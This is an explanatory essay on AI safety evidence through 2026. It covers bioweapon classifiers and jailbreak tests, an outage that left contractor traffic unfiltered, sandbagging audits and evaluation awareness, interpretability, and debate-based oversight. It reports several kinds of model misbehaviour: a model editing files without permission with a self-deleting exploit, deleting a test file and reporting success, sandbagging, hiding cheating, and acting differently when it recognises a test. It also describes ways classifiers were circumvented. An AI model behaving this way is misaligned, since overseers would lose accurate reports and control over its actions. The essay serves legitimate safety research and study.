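The main addition in ASL-3 was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what the user writes and what Claude answers, and block the exchange if it looks like weapons work. Anthropic described prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that might be acceptable but are close to dangerous ones, then generated artificial conversations of each type and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Users with a legitimate need, such as established research organizations, can apply for an exemption after Anthropic has checked who they are and how they protect their accounts.

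Slower monitors review conversations afterwards. They can't block anything, but they can use more computing power than the classifiers because no user is waiting for an answer. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks and hires firms to look for them on public forums and black markets. If a new jailbreak is found, the company can retrain the classifiers against it.

Account enforcement deals with the person behind the requests. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and lists biological misuse as one of seven kinds of harm. The news outlet WDBO reported that one request was for help making a virus more harmful. Such cases show that people attempt biological misuse, but not how many attempts went undetected. Enforcement also depends on records, because investigators cannot trace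 an unlogged conversation.

All the other layers depend on the security of the model weights, or parameters, because a thief could run a copy without classifiers, monitoring or an account that Anthropic could close. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls for ASL-3. One requires employees to get time-limited approval from a second person before they can access the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored, which gives the company time to notice a theft because the files are so large. With a hypothetical one terabyte of weights and a limit of one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than eleven days.

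ASL-3 security is not meant to stop government hackers who target Anthropic specifically, or insiders who already have access to the weights. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) noted that the company still applied ASL-3 security to much more capable models in August 2026, and called that level of security inadequate.

### Measuring missed requests, false alarms and cost

A filter that blocked every question about biology would catch all weapons work, but it would also block legitimate questions from hospitals and students. Safeguard evaluations therefore have to count false alarms as well as the harmful requests a filter misses. They also have to consider what the filter costs to run.

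Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) reports tests of classifiers the company was about to release. Testers used known jailbreak techniques to disguise 25 harmful biology questions, making about 10,000 variants, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. The classifiers also blocked every question from an internal trial about planning an attack. On two public sets of virology and hazardous-knowledge questions, they blocked 72.3% and 64.6%. These lower rates are less alarming because the sets exclude the most dangerous questions, and Anthropic didn't intend to block all the rest.

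Testing the classifiers against known attacks is little guide to how well they stop new ones, so Anthropic also invited the public to attack an earlier version, which guarded against chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past it on the first of eight questions, only four got answers to all eight. These four needed about 50 hours on average, and none needed fewer than 33. Their jailbreaks also tended to make the model less useful. On seven of the eight questions, answers that passed the grading had less relevant detail on average than answers from a version of the model without safeguards. However, the attackers moved on as soon as an answer passed, so some could perhaps have obtained more detail.

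Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers it released might be weaker than the ones people had attacked. It had made them smaller to save computing power and set them to raise fewer false alarms. In one comparison, they blocked 98.3% of a collection of strong past attacks, while an older system blocked 93.1%. That comparison covered only attacks Anthropic had already seen, and people outside the company may find others. On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's August 2026 report, the UK government's AI Security Institute was much better at discovering new jailbreaks than the company's other sources.

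False alarms matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every million conversations about biology come from people planning a weapon, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It would stop about 10 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. When Anthropic tested a quick way to retrain classifiers on newly found jailbreaks, the share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of a set of difficult biology questions that the classifier wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

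Claude Fable 5, a general-use model that Anthropic released in 2026, came with classifiers that blocked far more of biology. The company later retrained them with advice from outside experts. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the new version blocks many fewer harmless requests and still generally blocks harmful ones. In 2025, Anthropic said that its classifiers added a moderate amount of computing but gave no figure.

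Based on this evidence, Anthropic made a testable prediction that strong, publicly known universal jailbreaks would exist on at most one day in every five to ten. That would be poor protection against someone who needs a single answer. It would be better against someone who needs help for months, although a patient attacker could save up questions for the days when a jailbreak works. Anthropic's argument depends on noticing working jailbreaks and stopping them quickly. In a footnote, Anthropic added that a period when the output classifiers were down and harmful questions got answers would be somewhat worse than a period with a working jailbreak. It expected such outages to be rare.

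### What novices achieved in a laboratory

None of these tests measured whether a model helps a person do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came much closer. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models. The safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured how much the models could help without them.

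Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only instruction was safety training, a session on using language models and a statement of the goals. They had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

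Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). That is a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Nine successes in total are too few for a more precise estimate. By a standard formula, a trial would need around 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

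Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that language models made success on a typical similar task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, and those who grew cells did so about six days sooner. The language models therefore seem more likely than not to have helped, but a very large effect seems unlikely for those models and users.

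The transcripts suggest why the models' strong scores on question sets did not lead to success in the lab. The models could give participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

The trial can't settle whether Anthropic applied ASL-3 unnecessarily, since its interval still includes a benefit that many people would call significant. It also took place after the release of Opus 4, so the company could not have waited for it without delaying the model or releasing it with weaker protections. The models it tested are now more than a year old. Thezvi thinks a ratio such as 1.42 misses the main danger, which is that a model might let people do something they could not otherwise do. Five people completed the core sequence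 with only the internet, so this trial was not designed to detect that kind of change.

### Eleven months without classifiers

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its blocking classifiers had not run on any traffic from what it calls human feedback platforms, where people test Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

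The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off blocking and logging for the traffic that carried it, so neither the slower monitors nor any investigator received a record. This was a common-cause failure, in which one setting removed three layers: the classifiers, the monitors and account enforcement.

The only remaining safeguards were the refusal training of whatever model a contractor was using and the checks that outside vendors made before hiring people. Anthropic admitted that many of these vendors could not have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers. It wrote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have found work at a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer. Such a person would have had an opportunity every day, rather than on the one day in five to ten that Anthropic had predicted.

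Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those months. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming the company had ordered. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful might have had both harmful and harmless uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the danger to the public, partly because most conversations were short.

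This is reassuring up to a point. Staff read fewer than one conversation in a million exchanges, and relied on a single model, Sonnet 5, to choose nearly all of them. If it failed to recognize a disguised request, nobody would have read it. But a serious weapons project would have needed many conversations, and the model would have had to miss every one.

None of the tests described so far would have revealed the gap. Opus 4 would have scored the same on every capability test whether or not contractors' conversations went through a classifier. The classifier could have made no mistakes in its own tests and still given no protection on the contractors' platforms, because their requests never reached it.

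A simple formula shows how much coverage matters. If a share u of harmful requests takes an unprotected route, and the classifier misses a share m of the rest, the share that gets through is

u + (1 − u) × m

Anthropic's test found a 99.7% block rate, so m is 0.003. If 1% of harmful requests took an unprotected route, about 1.3% would get through in total, more than four times the 0.3% measured in the classifier test. An attacker who knew about the route would use it every time, so u would be 1 and the quality of the classifier would make no difference.

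To find such a gap, someone has to check coverage. They could list every route by which anyone can use a model, and compare the number of exchanges on each route with the number the classifier examined. For the contractors' platforms, those numbers would have been 133 million and zero. They could also send through each route a harmless test message that the classifier should block, and confirm that it was blocked and recorded. The list of routes has to come from a source independent of the safety logs, such as server usage or payments to vendors, because the logs in this case were empty and a checker who started from them would have seen nothing missing.

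Anthropic had planned something similar. In its 2025 safeguards report, it promised to keep an inventory of its models across products and to test whether the safeguards worked equally well in all of them. But its February 2026 risk report, published while the gap was open, did not treat the contractors' platforms as a place where misuse could happen.

Anthropic has since corrected the February report, raising its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) places the change in the category for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar gaps exist. It had already found a different failure on the same platforms after an outside tip in April 2026, when it confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it for work outside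 their assignments. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Thezvi concludes from the two cases that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may have gone around them instead.

### Comparing four developers

Attackers can also use another company's model. The nonprofit FAR.AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail once*, compared the safeguards of four developers' models in July 2026. It found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 in xAI's Grok 4.5. Finding one cost an estimated $278 for Gemini and $58 for Grok, while more than $14,200 of searching found none in either of the other two.

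FAR.AI attributes the difference to independent layers that an attacker would have to defeat at the same time. This is plausible, but the four models differ in many ways, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of layering from the quality of each layer. FAR.AI used only readily available attacks and warns that a model that passed is not necessarily secure. Researchers had shown in 2025 that staged attacks could beat a layered pipeline built for testing. The comparison measured resistance to jailbreaks, so it would not have exposed a route like the contractors', which didn't require jailbreaking the classifiers.

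### Where the thresholds stand in 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, resembles the biological part of the old CBRN-3. The third-party summary *CB Threat Models* defines a CB-1 model as one that can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Another summary from the same site, *Section 2*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold. It also describes a shift in method from ruling capabilities in or out toward an overall judgment of risk.

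The CB-2 threshold concerns new kinds of weapons, which could be worse than any that exist. Anthropic has reworded the threshold, which used to cover models that could significantly help certain attackers and now covers models that could substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic calls this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

The change looks larger than that. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but still places them below the new threshold. Under the old wording, it would have been hard to rule out that they had crossed the threshold. A test of whether a model can replace an expert may well be easier to define than a test of significant help, but it leaves out other ways a model could contribute. This omission also worries thezvi. When Anthropic had doubts about Opus 4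 in 2025, it strengthened the safeguards. This time it narrowed the threshold's definition, although it also kept strict biological classifiers on Fable 5.

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Claude Opus 5.5, which followed in September, needs a separate assessment.

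## Looking inside the model when behavior tests may mislead

Anthropic's biology tests can rule out a dangerous skill only if the model doesn't sandbag (deliberately underperform). A model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, could sandbag or behave well only until the test ends.

Models could come to sandbag in several ways. The journalist Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks a misaligned model might underperform to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. A person could also instruct a model to sandbag. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, add that a developer could cause it by accident, for instance if training meant to remove a dangerous skill only hides it.

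Evaluation awareness can make a passed test much weaker evidence that a model is aligned. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in ten is misaligned, that a misaligned model fails 80% of the tests it doesn't recognize, and that an aligned model always passes. If no model recognizes the test, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 2%. If misaligned models recognize the test 75% of the time, and always pass when they do, a pass lowers it only to about 8%.

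Interpretability might help because a model may have less control over its internal computations than over its words. Training mostly rewards models for their outputs, so it puts less direct pressure on them to make their internal computations look innocent. Researchers can look for signs of deception in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it works. But the tools that read activations also make mistakes, and a pattern that seems to indicate dishonesty may only reflect an odd writing style.

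### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a bad objective that researchers had planted in a model. The researchers trained the model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to Techzine's *Anthropic unveils audit agents to detect AI misalignment*, three of the four found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

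The teams' methods included interpreting activations, manipulating prompts and analyzing the training data. Since the successful teams had several kinds of access, the experiment supports giving auditors more than chat access, but it doesn't isolate what interpretability contributed. Training data is also unusually informative when somebody has deliberately trained in the objective, whereas an objective that arose by accident might leave no such evidence.

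Anthropic later built three AI agents to speed up this work. One investigates a model freely with interpretability and other tools, one runs structured behavior tests, and one writes prompts meant to provoke bad behavior. Techzine reports that combining several agents exposed up to 42% of the hidden traits, and that traits appearing only in particular contexts were especially hard to find. At that rate, the agents can find real problems for people to follow up, but their finding none is weak evidence that a model is safe.

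The four teams had only one model to examine, and it was guilty. An auditor who suspected every model would have done well.

### The sandbagging game

In an experiment by Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models, only some of which were sandbagging. A blue team had to decide which ones were, and on which tests. The red team made models sandbag by password-locking them, which means training them to do badly unless the input contains a certain signal. The red team could then prove that a model still had the ability by including the signal.

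The five models had code names:

- Cedar sandbagged on many kinds of test. The red team had trained it to imitate a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, so it made the mistakes that a weak model would really make.
- Oak sandbagged only on hacking challenges. It did badly when the descriptions of its tools had the usual four-space indentation and better when they had two spaces.
- Baobab was innocent, but it overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. Oak had the same habits.
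- Maple was innocent, but it sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning.
- Yew was innocent. It was a copy of the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger.

The blue team could compare each model with the small Llama model, which it knew to be honest. After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, it had classified one of the five correctly. It rightly suspected Oak, but it also thought each innocent model was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and it recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. With another 80 hours and permission to train, it classified two correctly, compared with an average of two and a half from flipping a coin for each model.

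| Method | Cedar | Oak | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed | Some suspicion | Many |
| Trying different prompts | Missed | Score rose 8 points | Many |
| Deception probes | Clear signal on many tests | No usable signal | Baobab and Maple |
| Training on one correct answer | Caught | Score rose 35 points, but only in an experiment after the game | Some, including Baobab |

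The first two methods use only behavior. An AI tool that read Baobab's transcripts flagged the model for scoring almost exactly 50%. The blue team also suspected Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, although this was normal for the small Llama model. Many of the new prompts the team tried in order to bring out hidden ability raised innocent models' scores at least as much as Cedar's. Behavior tests had done better in an easier practice game, where the sandbaggers had learned from instructions to underperform rather than from a real weak model. The team caught one of the two sandbaggers in that game and accused no innocent model.

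The probes were simple classifiers that looked for signs of deception in a model's activations. The blue team had each model play honest and dishonest characters, then trained the probe to tell the two apart. Cedar's scores were high on many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But double negatives also set off the probes, which made Baobab look deceptive. Maple seemed suspicious because the team had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared when they later used a larger set. Oak's probe didn't respond even when the team told the model to sandbag, so the team rightly ignored its readings.

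Further training worked best. The blue team trained the suspect model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger Claude model. This raised Cedar's scores above the level that the password unlocked. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges, which is why it missed Oak. The same training raised Baobab's score on a set of science questions by 10 points, so a rise alone didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly perfect scores after this training, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the one game it had seen.

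Training on a different task helped against Cedar but not against a selective sandbagger such as Oak, so the blue team's training examples had to match the test. This result supports Barnett and Thiergart's warning that retraining can't draw out an attack if nobody has an example of a successful one.

Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. This helps with capability tests, because a developer can measure what a model can do without knowing why it scored low before. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the test tasks. They also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. But a model of the second kind might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, which the password-locked models had no need to do. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same Llama model, and only one blue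 team played, so the game doesn't provide a reliable success rate for any method.

### Why a fall from 13% to 0.4% is hard to interpret

Training a model on the right answer works for a skill, where the aim is the highest score. But when the aim is to reduce bad conduct, the measured rate can fall either because the model has improved or because it has become better at recognizing tests.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran into this problem in a study presented in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. As a measurable proxy, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They found covert actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

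The researchers then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. The rules also required the models to report violations and to refuse any task they could not do honestly. On 26 evaluations with more than 180 situations, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though serious failures still occurred in rare cases. Different researchers had built these situations separately from the training ones, so the models could not have done well just by memorizing their training.

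The trained models also recognized tests more often. To find out whether this affected their behavior, the researchers edited the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Covert actions increased when they removed thoughts about being tested and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use. Ordinary training to make models more capable also increased their awareness of tests, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by leaving out the training against deception.

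Test awareness would have to increase greatly to explain the whole fall in o3's rate of covert actions, from 13% to 0.4%. Suppose the model never acts covertly in tests it recognizes, and training didn't change its behavior in tests it doesn't recognize. The share of tests it fails to recognize would then have to shrink to about 3% of what it was. A change that large seems unlikely, so the training probably improved the model's behavior somewhat, but the calculation can't show by how much.

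Another result suggests that the real gain may be much smaller than thirtyfold. OpenAI had a separate test built from conversations like those of ordinary users, which included chances to falsely claim that a task was done. Deception on this test fell by just over half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two tests use different methods and says it doesn't fully know why the second drop was smaller. Evaluation awareness is one possible reason.

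Editing the chain of thought can only change reasoning that the model writes down, so this check would miss a model that recognized a test without writing that it had.

### Internal evidence on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognized tests without saying so. It had given the model only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. In its April 2026 *System card*, the company called the model the best-aligned it had released on nearly every measure, but thought it probably posed a greater alignment risk than any earlier model because it could do more damage and people gave it more freedom. Much of the evidence about the model's conduct came from simulated conversations run by another AI system, so it mattered whether the model recognized them as simulations.

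To find out, Anthropic trained an earlier version of the same model as an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in plain language. In scenarios that didn't mention testing, the researchers found signs in about 29% of conversations that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. These signs appeared in 7.6% of individual replies, usually with no mention of testing in the text, and another 9.4% were unclear. In one scenario, a user of an illegal online market asked for help buying weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and discussed nuclear proliferation as if the danger were real, but the verbalizer described the exchange as a safety evaluation.

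For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 replies from real coding work inside the company and found signs of test awareness in only seven. This makes it less likely that the verbalizer reports test awareness indiscriminately. It could still produce false positives in high-stakes conversations, which coding sessions seldom resemble.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting differently as a result. To check whether the suspicion changes behavior, Anthropic used steering, a form of the representation engineering that Dung and Mai studied. The researchers found patterns for recognizing a test, for being monitored and for acting differently when observed, and subtracted each in turn from the model's activations during simulated conversations. Misbehavior rose moderately, mostly because the model helped more with harmful requests. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation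 changed little. As a control, the researchers subtracted unrelated patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. This had smaller effects or none distinguishable from chance.

This is better evidence than OpenAI could get by editing written reasoning, because steering can also affect recognition that the model doesn't write down. It suggests that the model's low scores for deception did not depend mainly on recognizing the test. But Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of the model, and it kept the subtraction weak because a stronger one produced broken outputs, so some awareness could have survived.

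### What the model's activations added to its behavior

Internal evidence was also useful after researchers had seen something odd. In one case from the *System card*, an early version of Mythos Preview edited files it had no permission to edit, using an exploit that deleted itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model gave the plausible reason that this would keep later file comparisons clean. But patterns that Anthropic associates with concealment and manipulation were active as the model wrote and ran the code, and the verbalizer described the step as a cleanup to avoid detection.

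In another case, the model accidentally saw the answer to a problem it was meant to solve itself. No worrying pattern was active when it wrote the overly broad database search that exposed the answer, which suggests the exposure was accidental. Patterns for cheating and avoiding suspicion became active once it had the answer, and the model then submitted the leaked number with an artificially wide margin of error. Its written reasoning already revealed the deception, and the activations mainly helped to distinguish the accident from the cover-up.

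Anthropic also used such patterns to search for problems. During training, it flagged conversations in which a pattern associated with deception, unsafe behavior or a similar concept was unusually strong. It filtered out those where the model was only reading or writing fiction about the subject, and had people review the most worrying groups. Anthropic never trained the model directly on these readings, in line with Shah and colleagues' advice to keep a monitor's outputs out of training.

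The tools sometimes disagreed. In a coding task, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer repeatedly described concern about a grader. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into separate patterns called features, showed features for knowingly breaking rules but none for a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the missing feature. This may be right, but the company also warns that the verbalizer can invent details, and nobody has an independent record of the model's thoughts to check either tool against.

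Even a well-identified feature can be hard to interpret. Researchers studied a session in which the model searched for passwords. Strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code often made the model stop and refuse rather than search more, perhaps because the feature also represents the action as wrong. Weakening the feature reduced the searching too, but the model then carried on with the task normally. An alarm based on that feature could therefore go off both when a model is about to do harm and when it is about to refuse.

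To check for sandbagging, Anthropic relied mostly on reading transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher reviewed the 20 transcripts or parts of transcripts that scored above a low threshold. One showed possible sandbagging. The model had found the correct answers by cheating, then chose a less accurate submission to avoid looking suspicious. This was not a typical case, because the model was hiding its cheating rather than a skill. But reading transcripts also failed to catch Cedar, and finding no sandbagging this way can't rule out a model that imitates a weaker one well.

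The largest gap was in what the tests covered. Anthropic didn't realize how risky the early versions were when it first let its staff use them. Its simulated conversations didn't reliably reproduce the long sessions on computers with network access where the serious incidents happened. Internal use led to a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. Interpretability helped explain them afterwards, but it can't reveal how a model would act in a situation nobody has put it in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that evaluating and monitoring such models has become more difficult.

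### Later models

Before Mythos Preview, thezvi predicted in *Claude Opus 4.6* that future Claude models would get better at telling tests from real use and mention it less. He expected them to leave it out sometimes for strategic reasons and sometimes because it seemed too obvious to mention.

The second half of the prediction has not held for every model. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, Opus 4.8 wrote about being in a test more often than Mythos Preview did, although an outside set of tests suggested the opposite. Anthropic responded by relying on trial use inside the company and on test environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real work. The commentary takes this as an admission that the usual tests were mostly useless. That goes too far if the model really cannot tell the new environments from real work, but showing this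 requires a good measure of the model's awareness of being tested.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again reported significant evaluation awareness that the model did not always put into words. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 roughly as well aligned as Opus 4.8 and slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview. The model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and interpretability analysis indicated that it recognized them as transgressions at the time. If this is correct, teaching the model which actions are out of bounds would not be enough, because it already represents them that way and sometimes takes them anyway.

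Kumari reports that by September, Anthropic thought its models might recognize tests more consistently than its researchers could detect. It was building test scenarios from real internal work to make them more realistic. It also intended to keep sources of evidence that don't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models in use.

### How much weight interpretability can bear

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind helped found mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behavior. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) says he no longer thinks this research is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for systems far more intelligent than people. By highly reliable, he means perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. In an introduction to an interview with him, Wiblin reports that Nanda now thinks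 the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

Nanda's reasons are that the tools make errors, that researchers have no answer key to check them against, and that failing to find deception doesn't prove there is none. Models also represent many concepts with overlapping sets of numbers, which makes the concepts hard to separate. He thinks critics of behavior tests see the flaws in those tests clearly but don't hold interpretability to the same standard. He still wants interpretability as one layer among several, because its errors may differ from those of other methods. An imperfect signal can be very useful for systems that are dangerous but not yet superintelligent.

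Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that interpretability is a realistic route to reliable safeguards. As Nanda summarizes the argument, a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. One commenter on Nanda's post added that researchers wouldn't have to understand everything, because if they understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever was hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts they try to explain. Nanda worried that many pieces that each make sense could still combine into something nobody expected.

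A more modest hope is to build a lie detector. If a model represents facts in a simple and consistent way, researchers could look for cases where it states the opposite of what it represents as true. This would expose schemes that involve lying, even if researchers understood nothing else about the model. But models can deceive people without stating anything false. For example, Oak could fail a hacking challenge by using its tools badly, and Mythos Preview left the deleted test file out of an otherwise accurate report.

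Other critics are more pessimistic than Nanda. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that almost anything people want to do with interpretability is easier without it, especially countering deceptive models. The sandbagging game partly supports this, since training on a single correct answer worked better than the probes. But that kind of training brings out skills, and it would not have revealed how often Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested without saying so.

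Even a mediocre internal check can help if it fails for different reasons than the behavior test. In the earlier example, a model that passes a test it might recognize still has about an 8% chance of being misaligned. Suppose an internal check catches half of the misaligned models that pass and wrongly flags 10% of the aligned ones. A model that passes both then has about a 5% chance of being misaligned. However, only about three in ten flagged models would be misaligned, so a developer would need some way to follow up on an alarm.

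The sandbagging game slightly supports the idea that behavior tests and probes miss different things, though with only two sandbaggers this could easily be luck. The probes detected Cedar's sandbagging, which the behavior tests missed. Oak's behavior raised suspicion even though the probes missed its sandbagging. The false alarms overlapped more, with both the transcript readers and the probes wrongly flagging Baobab because of its strange style.

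Evidence from inside a model may also fail to persuade people. A commenter on Nanda's post doubted that it would convince anyone who had not seen the model misbehave. The blue team saw high probe readings for Cedar on test after test, but didn't trust them and recommended releasing the model.

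## Supervising a stronger system: a safety case built on debate

Taylor and colleagues could score the blue team's verdicts in the sandbagging game because the red team knew the answers. Harder work, such as new research, has no answer key, so testing it requires a grader who can tell good work from bad. People can't reliably do that when the model understands the subject better than they do.

The problem remains when the grader is an AI model. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that solve hard science problems by shortcuts, such as finding a number by trial and error instead of doing the analysis the problem is meant to test. AI auditors tended to miss such shortcuts on problems beyond their own abilities. They also disagreed with each other, with Gemini and Claude each flagging about 26% of the same 300 solutions and GPT-5.2 flagging 46%.

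One method of scalable oversight that might help weaker graders is debate, which the researcher Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018.

### How a debate works

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite answers to questions about science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never flew will probably choose exploratory research, which is wrong. The debate then goes as follows:

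1. The judge picks an answer and states a level of confidence.
2. The researchers assign one answer to each copy. Both copies write an argument of up to 100 words without seeing what the other is writing.
3. Each copy reads the other's argument and responds. They stop after three turns each.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks again.

The copy with the true answer might bring up Concorde's passenger flights, which its opponent would have to explain away. The judge can notice that the explanation is poor without knowing anything about aviation policy.

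When developers use debate for training, they also reward the winner, so the model learns to argue in ways that win. Supporters of debate expect lies to be harder to defend than to expose. If they are right, honesty is the winning strategy, even on questions the judge could not have answered alone.

A research paper contains too many claims for a person to hear arguments about all of them. In larger designs, the debaters therefore pick one disputed claim, break it into smaller claims, and repeat the process until they reach something a person can check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) supports this in theory, showing that for certain idealized problems a judge needs to inspect very little of the exchange.

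### Four claims about a research assistant

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ask what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They imagine a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside a company, and worry that it might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The model works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labor, and sends back a paper. Staff then reset the data center. A second copy of the model answers researchers' questions but can't run code, and it would need a similar safety case of its own.

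The argument begins with the claim that training has made the model good at debate, meaning that it has reached an approximate equilibrium where neither debater could gain much by playing differently. Developers can check whether further training still improves the model. They can also freeze one debater and keep training its opponent to see whether the frozen one starts losing. They can't yet rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. This resembles sandbagging, but it corrupts the training as well as the test. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a solution a major gap.

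The safety case also requires that systems that debate well give mostly honest answers. Developers can't check this by comparing answers with the truth, since they want to use debate on questions where nobody knows the truth. Buhl and colleagues instead imagine a complete debate that follows every path of argument and counterargument to its end, with a judge at each endpoint. Such a debate would take far too long to hold, but they assume its verdicts would mostly be true. A real debate follows only one of these paths. If both debaters are skilled, they should anticipate the others, so the result should usually match the complete debate's.

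Debate fails if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find in any practical amount of time. In a newer design called prover-estimator debate, one model breaks its conclusion into smaller claims and the other estimates the probability that each is true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarizes the theoretical result that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one if the problem is stable. Stability means that small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the final answer. On an unstable problem, the method returns no answer, which is safe but not useful. Nobody knows how many research questions are stable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats the design as progress because earlier methods with proofs covered only limited classes of problems.

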